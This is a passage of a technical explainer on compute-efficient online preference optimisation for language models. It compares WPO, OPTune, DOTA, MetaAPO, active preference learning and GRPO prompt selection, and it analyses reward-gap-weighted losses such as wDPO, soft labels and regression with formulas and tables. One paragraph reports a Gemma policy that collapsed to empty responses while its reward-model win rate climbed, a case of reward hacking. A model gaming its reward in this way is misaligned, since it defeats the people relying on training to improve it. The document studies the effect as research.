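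In tests with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from other models, WPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than DPO. Averaged over five runs, the rate was 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO for a Mistral-7B model, and 33.8% and 28.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. OPTune's pairs come from earlier versions of the policy, whose responses are likely to be closer to the policy's own than other models' responses are, so the weights would probably be closer to 1 and the benefit smaller.

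Most of the improvement came from the rejected responses. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the chosen response's probability usually did worse than plain DPO. If the same holds for stale pairs, OPTune could keep a high-scoring chosen response and generate just one new response to compare it with, which would take half as much generation as a new pair.

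Reweighting the stored pairs cannot add responses they lack, so if none contains the bleach answer, no choice of weights will teach the policy to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap to training on the policy's own responses. WPO also reduced some other abilities. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mixture of its own responses and GPT-4's, the model scored 66.7% on GSM8K with WPO, compared with 75.1% with DPO and 75.8% before preference training.

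## Other ways to choose which prompts get new responses

OPTune selects prompts by the reward of their current responses, but other methods use other signals. DOTA, a 2026 method for online DPO, favours groups of similar prompts on which the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. MetaAPO, from 2025, checks how well the policy fits an existing pair of responses to each prompt. Both select prompts before the policy generates new responses. In their developers' experiments, both matched or exceeded the results of full regeneration, with DOTA generating responses for 30% of the prompts and MetaAPO for 58%. Experiments that selected pairs after generation were less encouraging, because random choice did about as well as the selection methods and took far less time.

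### Before or after generation

*Active learning*, the standard approach to choosing training data, picks the unlabelled examples whose labels would be most informative. *SPROUT* (2026), which presents a method for training image generators, points out that this requires the examples to exist already. In online training the examples are the policy's own responses, and generating them takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning models. Skipping prompts in advance can save generation, while choosing among finished responses saves only training, unless it leads to reusing or replacing some of them.

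The difference is large when generation takes 71.8% of the time, the share Chen and colleagues measured. The table is based on the assumption that each stage's time is proportional to the number of prompts it covers, and it excludes selection time.

| Prompts given new responses | Prompts trained on | Time per iteration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 30% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
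| 30% | All (OPTune at ρ = 0.3) | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 30% | The same 30% (DOTA) | 0.30 | 3.33 |

These methods choose prompts before the policy has written the responses that would show whether a prompt is useful, so each relies on a substitute. OPTune uses the scores of earlier responses to the same prompt, DOTA uses new responses to similar prompts, and MetaAPO uses a pair from an offline dataset.

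### DOTA, step by step

Zhang and colleagues developed DOTA for a large pool of prompts. The policy answers only 30% of them in each iteration.

1. Draw a random 3% of the prompts, generate two responses to each, and label the pairs with a reward model.
2. Use these pairs to adjust an *embedding model*, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The adjustment moves each prompt's numbers closer to those of the same prompt together with its two responses, and away from those of other prompts' pairs.
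3. Convert every prompt in the pool with the adjusted model, and sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
4. Pick the cluster with the highest sampling score, draw some of its prompts, and generate and label a pair for each.
5. Calculate the value of the new pairs, and update the sampling scores.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the new pairs amount to 30% of the pool.
7. Train on the new pairs with the DPO loss, make the resulting model the new reference, and return to step 4 for the next iteration.

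Step 2 is meant to group prompts by the pairs they are likely to produce. Two questions can look alike but require different knowledge, and this difference is visible only in the answers.

Zhang and colleagues call the value of a pair its *preference perplexity*, or PFP:

PFP = log π(y⁻ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x).

It is positive when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. In the wine-stain example, the chosen paragraph had a log-probability of −60 and the rejected line −45, so the PFP is −45 + 60 = 15. If the reward model had preferred the line, the PFP would be −15. The policy already calculates both log-probabilities while writing the responses, so the score takes no extra compute.

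The sampling score comes from the theory of *multi-armed bandits*, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try every machine often enough to learn which pays best, but also wants to spend most of the money on that one. DOTA treats each cluster as a machine and its average PFP as the payout. The sampling score of cluster j is

average PFP of cluster j + α · √(2 ln T / (Tⱼ + 1)), with α = K / (1 + T),

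where Tⱼ is the number of times step 4 has picked cluster j, T is the total number of picks, and K is the number of clusters. The second term is a bonus for clusters that the process has rarely visited, and α makes it shrink over time.

The bonus shrinks quickly. With 125 clusters, the number Zhang and colleagues used for one of their datasets, a cluster picked only once has a bonus of about 35 after two picks in total, 2.2 after 125 and 0.3 after 1,000. PFP can easily vary by more than that from pair to pair, so after the early rounds the average PFP almost completely determines the choice. The published pseudocode also carries the counts and collected pairs over from one iteration to the next, so a cluster's average can include scores from earlier versions of the policy.

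DOTA avoids two weaknesses of ranking prompts by reward. It uses the reward model only to compare two responses to the same prompt, so an arbitrary offset in a prompt's scores has no effect. It also averages over many pairs, which is less noisy than relying on the score of a single response. Unlike OPTune, DOTA does not need a full first iteration. However, it cannot distinguish between two prompts in the same cluster.

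### What the score measures

Zhang and colleagues justify PFP as an estimate of the size of a pair's gradient, on the grounds that pairs with large gradients change the policy most. The gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = β σ(−m) · ∇(log π(y⁻ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x)),

and the expression in brackets is the PFP. If the implicit margin m stays close to zero, σ(−m) stays close to 1/2, and the gradient is about β/2 times the gradient of the PFP. To keep m small, they replace the reference model whenever the policy has moved too far from it on any pair. Their settings keep m between −0.32 and 0.32, so σ(−m) stays between 0.42 and 0.58.

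The approximation is reasonable, but their conclusion that a pair with a large PFP has a large gradient does not follow from it, because a quantity's size does not determine how fast it changes. A simple policy that picks a whole response in one step is a counterexample. Its probabilities are proportional to exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is a separate adjustable parameter for each response i, so the PFP of a pair is z⁻ − z⁺. Raising z⁻ by 0.1 raises the PFP by 0.1 whether the PFP starts at 15 or −15, so the gradient has the same size in both cases.

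The factor σ(−m) in the DPO gradient measures how badly the policy fits a pair, and the derivation replaces it with a constant. In a real language model, the rest of the gradient still differs in size between pairs, but for other reasons, such as the length of the responses and how similar they are.

Length also affects the PFP directly, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose each token has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the PFP is −100 + 150 = 50. If the reward model scores the shorter response higher, the PFP is −50. DOTA should therefore favour clusters in which the reward model usually scores the longer response higher, and training on those clusters would make the policy's responses longer.

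Zhang and colleagues do not divide the score by response length, because they want it to reflect the whole response. Testing a version that does would show how much of the benefit comes from length. This matters most for tests judged by language models, which tend to rate longer responses higher.

The score may still be useful despite its faulty derivation. When two responses are similar in length, a high PFP indicates that the policy is more likely to generate the one that the reward model scores lower. The policy plausibly learns more from such a pair than from one it already ranks correctly.

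### DOTA's results and what they cost

The main experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for three iterations and measured compute in EFLOPs, units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over nine benchmarks with fixed answers and over four open-ended tests.

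| Method | New responses for | Trained on | Fixed answers | Open-ended | EFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regeneration | 100% | 100% | 42.43 | 61.95 | 19.80 |
| Random selection | 30% | 30% | 39.25 | 57.21 | 5.82 |
| DOTA | 30% | 30% | 42.79 | 61.88 | 5.97 |
| Highest PFP after generation | 100% | 30% | 42.74 | 61.77 | 10.80 |

DOTA matched full regeneration with less than a third of the operations, and scored 3.5 points higher than random selection on the benchmarks with fixed answers. The pattern was similar for two smaller models. Qwen3-4B scored 52.60 with DOTA, 52.90 with full regeneration and 49.44 with random selection, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.57, 45.79 and 42.89 respectively. Each figure is an average of three runs, published without a measure of how much the runs varied. Still, an advantage of about three points over random selection on all three models is unlikely to be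 due to chance alone.

The cluster estimates seem to lose little information. Generating responses to every prompt and keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest PFP gave almost the same quality as DOTA but took nearly twice as many operations.

Other experiments separate the effect of clustering from that of the score. Sampling equally from every cluster gave Llama-3-8B an average of 39.65, hardly better than random selection. Always picking the cluster with the highest estimated PFP raised the average to 40.87. The bandit rule, which also explores other clusters, raised it to 42.79 and was the only one of the three to reach the level of full regeneration. When Zhang and colleagues formed the clusters using the reward gap instead of their own warm-up, the average was 40.56. That variant took 10.37 EFLOPs, because calculating the gaps requires responses to every prompt.

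The evidence for the warm-up is less clear. One table includes a version of DOTA that clusters the prompts with an unadjusted embedding model. Its accuracy and cost match random selection for all three models, apart from rounding. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce identical results three times, so the row may be a copying error. In a separate test, leaving out the warm-up lowered Llama's open-ended average from 61.88 to 60.38, still well above the 57.21 for random selection.

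Keeping only 30% of the pairs after generation saved 9.0 EFLOPs compared with full regeneration. If this saving is 70% of the training compute, a full run uses about 12.9 EFLOPs for training and 6.9 for generation. About two thirds of DOTA's saving in operations therefore comes from training on fewer pairs, which OPTune does not do.

DOTA reduces both stages to 30%, so its running time might fall by the same factor as its operations, about 3.3, even though operations are a poor guide to time when decoding is memory-bound. The main reason it might fall by less is that the bandit rule needs the results of one round before it can pick the next cluster. If each round covers only a few prompts, the batches are small and the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights. Picking several clusters at once would reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues report operations rather than running times,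 so the size of the effect is unknown.

The DOTA paper describes its method as the first data selection framework that minimizes the cost of producing preference data for online methods. OPTune, published two years earlier, also selects prompts to reduce this cost, but the DOTA experiments don't include it as a baseline. A comparison would be useful because the two methods treat unselected prompts differently. DOTA leaves them out of the iteration, while OPTune trains on their stored pairs. In the OPTune experiments, random selection with stored pairs did about as well as full regeneration on AlpacaEval. In the DOTA experiments, random selection without stored pairs scored more than three points below full regeneration. The models, tests and proportions of prompts selected also differ, so stored pairs are only one possible explanation for the different results.

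### MetaAPO: checking an existing pair

Many developers already have an offline preference dataset when they start online training. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, use such a dataset to decide where new responses are worth generating. Their method, MetaAPO, first measures how well the policy agrees with the offline pair for a prompt:

ℓ = log σ(m),

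where m is the pair's implicit margin. This is the DPO loss with the opposite sign, so a value near 0 means strong agreement and a very negative value means strong disagreement. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units turns ℓ into a weight w between 0 and 1. The program then draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the policy generates new responses if

u > w.

A prompt with w = 0.3 has a 70% chance of getting new responses. Unlike OPTune's fixed cut-off, this rule gives every prompt some chance in each round.

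For each selected prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a new pair. The policy then trains on both pairs, with the loss

L = −w · ℓ_offline − (1 − w) · ℓ_new.

With w = 0.3, the offline pair gets 30% of the weight and the new pair gets 70%. Each round of training uses only the selected prompts.

After every eight training steps, the small network updates its weights to lower the same loss on recent pairs while the policy stays fixed. This reduces w where the new pairs have a higher ℓ than the offline ones, and increases w where their ℓ is lower. Yang and colleagues interpret this difference in ℓ as the potential gain from generating new responses. But ℓ measures how well the policy already agrees with a pair, so a high value for the new pair may mean the policy has less to learn from it.

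OPTune could not use this rule on its stored pairs without changes, because it replaces the reference model at the start of every iteration, which resets m to 0 and ℓ to −0.69 for every pair. MetaAPO compares the policy with a fixed SFT model and briefly trains the policy on the offline data before selection begins, so the pairs already have different scores.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, with about 64,000 preference pairs. They also tested versions of MetaAPO with one component changed.

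| Method | Prompts given new responses | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 100% | 39.98% | 38.0% |
| MetaAPO | 58.4% | 43.21% | 43.9% |
| MetaAPO, random selection | 50.0% | 38.53% | 37.3% |
| MetaAPO, fixed threshold for ℓ | 53.3% | 42.92% | 40.7% |
| MetaAPO, all prompts selected | 100% | 42.04% | 40.2% |
| MetaAPO, equal weight for both pairs | 67.1% | 37.70% | 39.2% |

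MetaAPO did better than online DPO on both benchmarks, and it beat random selection by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 6.6 on Arena-Hard. Random selection generated responses for somewhat fewer prompts, but that probably does not explain the difference, because the version that selected every prompt did no better than MetaAPO.

A fixed threshold, which selects the prompts whose offline pairs have a low ℓ, came within 0.3 points of MetaAPO on AlpacaEval. That difference is too small to show which is better, because a win rate of 43% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The difference was larger on Arena-Hard. Much of MetaAPO's quality also comes from how it weights the offline and online pairs. Giving them equal weight lowered the AlpacaEval result by 5.5 points, even though the policy generated more responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, MetaAPO led online DPO by 1.0 point on AlpacaEval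 and 4.7 on Arena-Hard.

The 58% figure is what remains after the 42% reduction in online annotation (scoring new responses with a reward model) that Yang and colleagues report. It leaves out the offline dataset, whose preferences came from GPT-4. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Yang's group also measured running time, on eight H100 GPUs.

| Method | Generating and scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
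| Online DPO | 337 min | 58 min | 395 min |
| MetaAPO | 106 min | 59 min | 186 min |

MetaAPO was 2.1 times as fast overall. Training took as long as before because each selected prompt contributes two pairs. The two stages took 165 of MetaAPO's 186 minutes, and the table does not show how the other 21 were spent.

Skipping 42% of the prompts explains only part of the speed-up. If generation and scoring time had fallen in proportion, it would have been about 195 minutes instead of 106, and the whole run would have been 1.4 times as fast. The selected prompts may have needed shorter responses, or the two runs may have used the GPUs differently. Yang and colleagues attribute all the time saved to selection.

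### Active selection after generation

Oh and colleagues' experiments support random choice. They tested *active preference learning*, which looks for the most informative pairs among responses the policy has already written. The method first ranks prompts by entropy, a measure of the policy's uncertainty, estimated as the average of −log π(y | x) over a prompt's responses. Because −log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, it grows with response length, as PFP does, so prompts with long responses tend to rank high. The method then selects the pairs of responses to the top-ranked prompts that differ most in implicit reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). A reward model or a larger language model labels the selected pairs. The baseline picks the same number of pairs at random.

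Oh and colleagues ran both methods three times for each of 27 combinations of dataset, policy and judge. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in the other 10. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. When models from the GPT-5 family labelled the pairs and judged the results for Qwen2.5-7B, random choice was ahead by 4 to 7 percentage points with all three judges.

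Active selection also took about 20.2 times as long as random choice. One cycle of generating, selecting and training took 180.93 seconds on an H200 GPU with active selection and 8.95 seconds with random choice. The extra work includes generating more candidates and calculating the scores.

Active selection's clearest benefit was that it sometimes prevented a policy from losing its general abilities. In one run with Gemma-2B, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500 the policy gave an empty response to all 16 test prompts, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. On the harmlessness data, random choice lowered Gemma's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another, while active selection changed it by +0.1 and −0.4 points.

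Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages, since some collapsed and others did not. Active selection also did not reliably protect accuracy. On UltraFeedback, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by an average of 9.4 points with one reward model, while random choice raised it by 1.1. With another reward model, both methods lowered the accuracy of Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B by more than 9 points.

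This does not directly refute methods like OPTune and DOTA, which save time by generating fewer responses. Active preference learning is for situations where labels are scarce, as when people compare the responses. Here a reward model labels pairs in a tiny fraction of the time that generation takes, so labelling fewer pairs saves little. The factor of 20.2 comes from selecting after generation, whereas DOTA's selection required only about 3% to 7% more operations than random selection, depending on the model.

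The two also use different signals to choose prompts. Oh and colleagues tested only one combination of entropy and implicit reward, and high uncertainty about a prompt is not the same as a low reward or a high PFP.

Their explanation is harder to dismiss. They suggest that responses from a capable current policy are already so informative that a random sample is hard to improve on. If so, choosing prompts carefully would not help much either, and selecting them at random before generation would take the least compute. The small differences between OPTune and its random baseline fit this view, but the results for DOTA and MetaAPO do not. All the models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear which pattern holds for much larger ones.

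### When responses can only pass or fail

Choosing prompts has received more attention in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct. GRPO weights each response in a prompt's group by its *advantage*,

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the whole group passes or the whole group fails, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from those responses.

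For a prompt on which the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of eight responses contains both correct and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.9 or 0.1, and 34% at p = 0.95 or 0.05, so very hard prompts waste as much generation as very easy ones. According to *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), prompts of intermediate difficulty are the most informative.

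Pass/fail rewards make selection easier in one respect, because a success rate of 20% means the same thing for every prompt, while a reward model's score of 0.2 can mean different things for different prompts. With pass/fail rewards, a group of responses that all pass or all fail produces no update. DPO has no equivalent, because the higher-scoring response in a pair becomes the chosen one even if the two are almost equally good. An uninformative prompt therefore adds noise to DPO training.

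According to *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), the 2025 method GRESO uses past rewards to avoid wasted groups. Before the policy generates more responses, GRESO skips prompts whose earlier responses all received the same reward. Past rewards can become outdated as the policy improves, and they provide no information about prompts the policy has never tried.

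Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether such selection is worth the computation it requires. They compared methods at equal numbers of generated tokens and at equal training time, which completely changed the ranking of some methods. One type of *dense reward* scores each step of a solution by generating several continuations from it. After the same number of updates, this method was 1.5 points more accurate than ordinary GRPO, but the continuations used 91% of its tokens. With equal tokens, it made only 50 updates instead of 584, and its accuracy was 14.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO's.

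Choosing prompts before generation did better. In each step, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts and predicted the policy's success rate on each from its internal activity after it processed the prompt. They then trained the policy on the six prompts with predicted success rates closest to 50%, plus two others chosen at random. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same pool of prompts. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates did not reproduce the gains.

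A simpler filter similar to GRESO, based on each prompt's most recent group of responses, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.6 points. A method that generates responses first and then discards groups with identical rewards lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B, because the discarded responses counted towards the budget.

The lead from selection also shrank in a longer run with Qwen3-0.6B, from 1.9 points at the original budget to 0.5 at twice that budget. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, helped ordinary GRPO about as much as selection did. Singh and colleagues needed 54 pairs of runs to establish one of the two main gains and 60 to establish the other, while Chen and colleagues drew conclusions from differences of similar size without repeating any runs.

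Selection produced more groups with both correct and wrong answers in every setting with the standard learning rate. This is the usual explanation for such gains, but accuracy often stayed the same. Selection helped mainly when the policy was likely to fail on most of the candidate prompts, so that choosing those with a predicted success rate near 50% meant choosing easier ones. When Singh and colleagues targeted a rate of 25% instead of 50%, accuracy was 2.8 points lower for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point lower for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

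OPTune has no such target and always regenerates the responses with the lowest scores. If low scores mark the prompts that are hardest for the policy, a rule that skips the prompts with the very lowest scores might work better.

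## Weighting pairs by their reward gap

Ordinary online DPO labels every preference pair the same way, whether the reward model scored the chosen response 0.1 or 5 points above the rejected one. Chen and colleagues try to recover some of this lost information with wDPO, which multiplies each pair's loss by a weight between 0.5 and 1 that grows with the reward gap. The policy then learns somewhat faster from pairs with large gaps, but the loss still pushes the two responses apart without limit, however close their scores are. Other losses use the gap as a target and stop pushing once they reach it, and only these are designed to reach the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty.

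### The wDPO loss

Let Δ be the reward gap, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). For a single pair, the loss is

L = −σ(β₂Δ) · log σ(m),

where m is the implicit margin, −log σ(m) is the ordinary DPO loss, and β₂ is a constant that determines how quickly the weight rises with the gap. Unlike WPO's weights, which depend on how probable the responses are under the current policy, these weights depend only on the reward model. A constant that the reward model adds to all its scores for one prompt cancels out of Δ, so wDPO avoids the main problem with ranking prompts by score.

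With β₂ = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.525, a gap of 1 gives 0.731, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The largest of these gaps is 50 times the smallest, but its weight is only 1.89 times as large. The gap is never negative, because the higher-scoring response is always the chosen one. The weight is therefore 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 as the gap grows, so it can't make one pair count more than twice as much as another.

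Other values of β₂ spread the weights less for these three gaps:

| β₂ | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 | Largest weight / smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues call DPO a special case of wDPO. More exactly, it is the limit for large β₂, where every pair with any gap at all has a weight close to 1. Setting β₂ = 0 gives every pair a weight of 0.5, which halves the DPO loss. This has little effect with their optimizer, RMSProp, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size. Only the ratios between weights matter, so wDPO differs from DPO only for intermediate values of β₂, and the range of those values depends on the size of the gaps.

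The DPO gradient already contains a factor σ(−m), which can vary much more than the new weight. For example, for a pair with a reward gap of 5 that the policy has already learned, with a margin of 2, the product of the two factors is 0.12. For a near-tie with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of −2, the product is 0.46, almost four times as large. A near-tie can't outweigh a pair with a larger gap at the start of an OPTune iteration, because every margin is then zero.

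### A different pace towards the same target

The slope of the wDPO loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dm = −σ(β₂Δ) · σ(−m).

The slope of the wDPO loss with respect to the margin is negative at every finite margin, so for a pair that always has the same label, wDPO has no stopping point, and neither does DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only 52% of labellers would agree with the label on a pair with a reward gap of 0.1, but with enough training, either loss would make the policy's preference for the chosen response arbitrarily strong.

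In an idealized calculation, the weight changes this very little. Suppose each pair's margin starts at zero, moves independently of the others, and grows at a rate equal to the size of the slope. After t units of training with β₂ = 1, the margin m satisfies m + e^m − 1 = σ(Δ) · t.

| Loss and reward gap | Margin at t = 10 | Margin at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| wDPO, gap of 0.1 | 1.55 | 3.90 |
| wDPO, gap of 1 | 1.86 | 4.25 |
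| wDPO, gap of 5 | 2.17 | 4.56 |
| DPO, any gap | 2.18 | 4.57 |

At both times, the margin for the pair with a reward gap of 5 is 0.6 to 0.7 larger than the margin for the near-tie, although its reward gap is 4.9 larger. Both margins keep growing.

A single OPTune iteration probably doesn't get this far, but later iterations continue training on stored pairs, with the same wDPO weight each time.

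In a real policy, pairs also affect each other, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose the chosen response in one pair has a bulleted list, the rejected response in another pair has one, and the policy can learn only a general preference for or against lists. The first pair pushes this preference up, and the second pushes it down. With DPO, they balance at zero. If the first pair has a reward gap of 5 and the second a gap of 0.1, wDPO balances them at a margin of log(0.993 / 0.525) = 0.64 in favour of lists. The weight can therefore change what the policy learns when pairs conflict, but with two pairs it always shifts the balance by less than log 2, or 0.69.

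### Soft labels

A *soft label* gives the margin a place to stop. Instead of treating the chosen response as the certain winner, the loss uses the Bradley–Terry probability p = σ(Δ) that a labeller would prefer it:

L = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m).

This is the average DPO loss over many labellers who sometimes disagree. Its slope is σ(m) − p, which is zero when m = Δ. Training moves the margin toward the reward gap.

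With β₂ = 1, the wDPO weight is p itself, so wDPO is exactly the first term of the soft-label loss. It omits the second term, which pushes the margin down. That term's weight is only 0.007 for a reward gap of 5 but 0.475 for a gap of 0.1, so the two losses differ most on close pairs. At a margin of zero, wDPO pushes the responses in the pair with a gap of 0.1 apart about ten times as hard as the soft-label loss does.

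In the wine-stain example, the reward gap was 1.2, and one round of training raised the margin to 0.7. A soft label would let the margin rise to 1.2. With β = 0.1, that is a total shift of 12 in the difference between the two log-probabilities, compared with 7 after the first round. But soft labels alone would not stop OPTune from training too much on stored pairs, because the loss would push the margin up by another 1.2 after each reset of the reference model.

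### Weights, required margins and regression

Methods that use the reward gap fall into three families. wDPO belongs to the first, which multiplies the DPO loss by a weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, use a weight with no upper limit:

L = −Δ^α · log σ(m), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0, this is DPO. At α = 1, a pair with a gap of 5 has 50 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.1. A tie has a weight of 0 for any α above 0, whereas wDPO gives it 0.5.

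The formula works only if the gap isn't negative. It never is when the reward model labels the pairs itself, but when people label them, the reward model sometimes scores the rejected response higher. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that disagreed with the human label on about a third of test pairs. For such a pair, α = 1 gives a negative weight, which reverses the label, and α = 0.5 gives the square root of a negative number.

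The second family requires a larger margin for a larger gap. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* is the main example, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives its loss as

L = −log σ(m − δ), with δ = α · f(Δ),

where f is any increasing function and α sets the size of the offset δ. If δ is zero, this is DPO. As *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) explains, the policy has to favour the chosen response by more when its score is much higher. But the offset is not a stopping point either. The slope is −σ(δ − m), which gets smaller once the margin passes δ but never reaches zero. In the idealized calculation above, with δ = Δ, the margins at t = 100 would be 4.67, 5.55 and 9.51 for gaps of 0.1, 1 and 5. The differences between them are close to the differences between the gaps, but all three are about 4.5 too high.

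The third family uses regression, which fits the margin to the gap directly:

L = (m − Δ)².

*REBEL* (2024) solves a series of such least-squares problems, each on newly collected responses and with the previous policy as the reference. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO's implicit reward, training the policy so that its margins match an explicit reward model's gaps. It also considers a family of reward models, because any single one may be wrong.

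The table compares these losses on a pair with a gap of 5 and a pair with a gap of 0.1. The third column gives the ratio of their slopes at a margin of zero, and the last gives the margin at which training would stop.

| Method | Loss | Slope for gap 5 / slope for gap 0.1 | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 1 | None |
| wDPO, β₂ = 1 | −σ(Δ) log σ(m) | 1.9 | None |
| Reward difference optimization, α = 0.5 | −√Δ log σ(m) | 7.1 | None |
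| Reward difference optimization, α = 1 | −Δ log σ(m) | 50 | None |
| DPO with an offset, δ = Δ | −log σ(m − Δ) | 1.9 | None |
| Soft label | −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m) | 20 | m = Δ |
| Regression | (m − Δ)² | 50 | m = Δ |

With these settings, wDPO and DPO with an offset give pairs the same relative weights at the start of an iteration and differ only as the margins grow.

Soft labels and regression both stop changing a pair's margin once it equals the reward gap. When a pair with a gap of 5 has reached a margin of 4, the soft label hardly pushes the margin higher, because the probabilities σ(4) and σ(5) differ by only 0.011. Regression still pushes in proportion to the remaining difference of 1. It therefore fits large gaps more precisely, but is also more sensitive to a few very large gaps that are mistakes.

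IPO also uses regression, but its target is the same for every pair. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, tested it on pairs that all had the same reward gap. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Weighting pairs by their gaps would have had no effect there, but a finite target still could. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.1% on five benchmarks with IPO's squared loss and 41.0% with DPO. This is weak evidence for a finite target, since one benchmark has only 30 problems, and a single extra correct answer there accounts for 0.7 of the 2.1 points.

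All the losses in the table depend only on the margin, so the policy can lower any of them while making the chosen response less probable. Sun and colleagues replace the margin with min(a, −αb), where a and b are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and α is a constant. The loss can then fall only if the smaller of the two terms improves. With the DPO loss function, this raised the average from 41.0% to 44.5%.

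### Which losses lead to the reward-maximizing policy

DPO's derivation shows that under the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, the margin m between any two responses to the same prompt equals their reward gap Δ. Conversely, if m = Δ for every such pair, then β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) is the same for every response to a prompt. Since the probabilities must add up to one, only the optimal policy satisfies this condition.

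Soft labels and regression therefore recover this policy if the model can represent it, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the pairs connect all the responses that the reference model could write, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. The result then doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses or how often each pair appears, because the same policy minimizes the loss on every pair.

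Real training uses only two responses per prompt, which falls far short of the third assumption. *REBEL* reports theoretical guarantees that match the best available for the *agnostic* setting, which drops the first assumption, so the model may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Even a perfect result is optimal only for the reward model and reference model in use.

DPO would also recover the optimal policy if the labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, because its average loss would then be the soft-label loss. wDPO would overshoot even then. Suppose that when the lower-scoring response wins the draw, the weight uses the negative gap. The average loss is lowest where

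e^m = p · σ(β₂Δ) / ((1 − p) · σ(−β₂Δ)) = e^((1 + β₂)Δ),

that is, at a margin of (1 + β₂)Δ. With β₂ = 1, the margin would be twice the reward gap, which is the optimum for a KL penalty half as strong. With OPTune's fixed labels, neither loss has a finite optimum for a pair taken by itself.

This theory matters less for short training runs. If training stops while the margins are still well below the gaps, all of these losses push the margins in the same direction and differ mainly in how much weight they give each pair.

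### Results with language models

Chen and colleagues compared wDPO with DPO at several regeneration ratios, using OPTune's prompt selection and the same learning rates, optimizer and length limits for both. They report that wDPO did significantly better in the LIMA comparisons judged by GPT-4, and that it reached the same win score sooner. An iteration takes almost the same time with either loss, because the reward model has already scored the responses. wDPO can therefore save time only by needing fewer iterations.

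The chart of results gives no exact values, so it is unclear whether wDPO's lead exceeds the win score's standard error of about 5 points. The AlpacaEval comparison included no online models trained with ordinary DPO, so it can't confirm the advantage.

Chen and colleagues also do not give the value of β₂. Their appendix on training settings lists the learning rate, optimizer, warm-up, batch size and sampling settings, but neither β₂ nor the β inside the margin. They do not report the distribution of reward gaps either. Working out how much the weights varied requires both β₂ and this distribution, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to choose their own β₂.

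Wang and colleagues tested their uncapped weights offline on Alpaca-7B, using a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and one of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). Three language models judged 300 pairs of responses for each dataset, and a majority vote decided each pair.

| Dataset | Weighted DPO better | Tie | Ordinary DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 41.7% | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| TL;DR | 49.7% | 8.0% | 42.3% |

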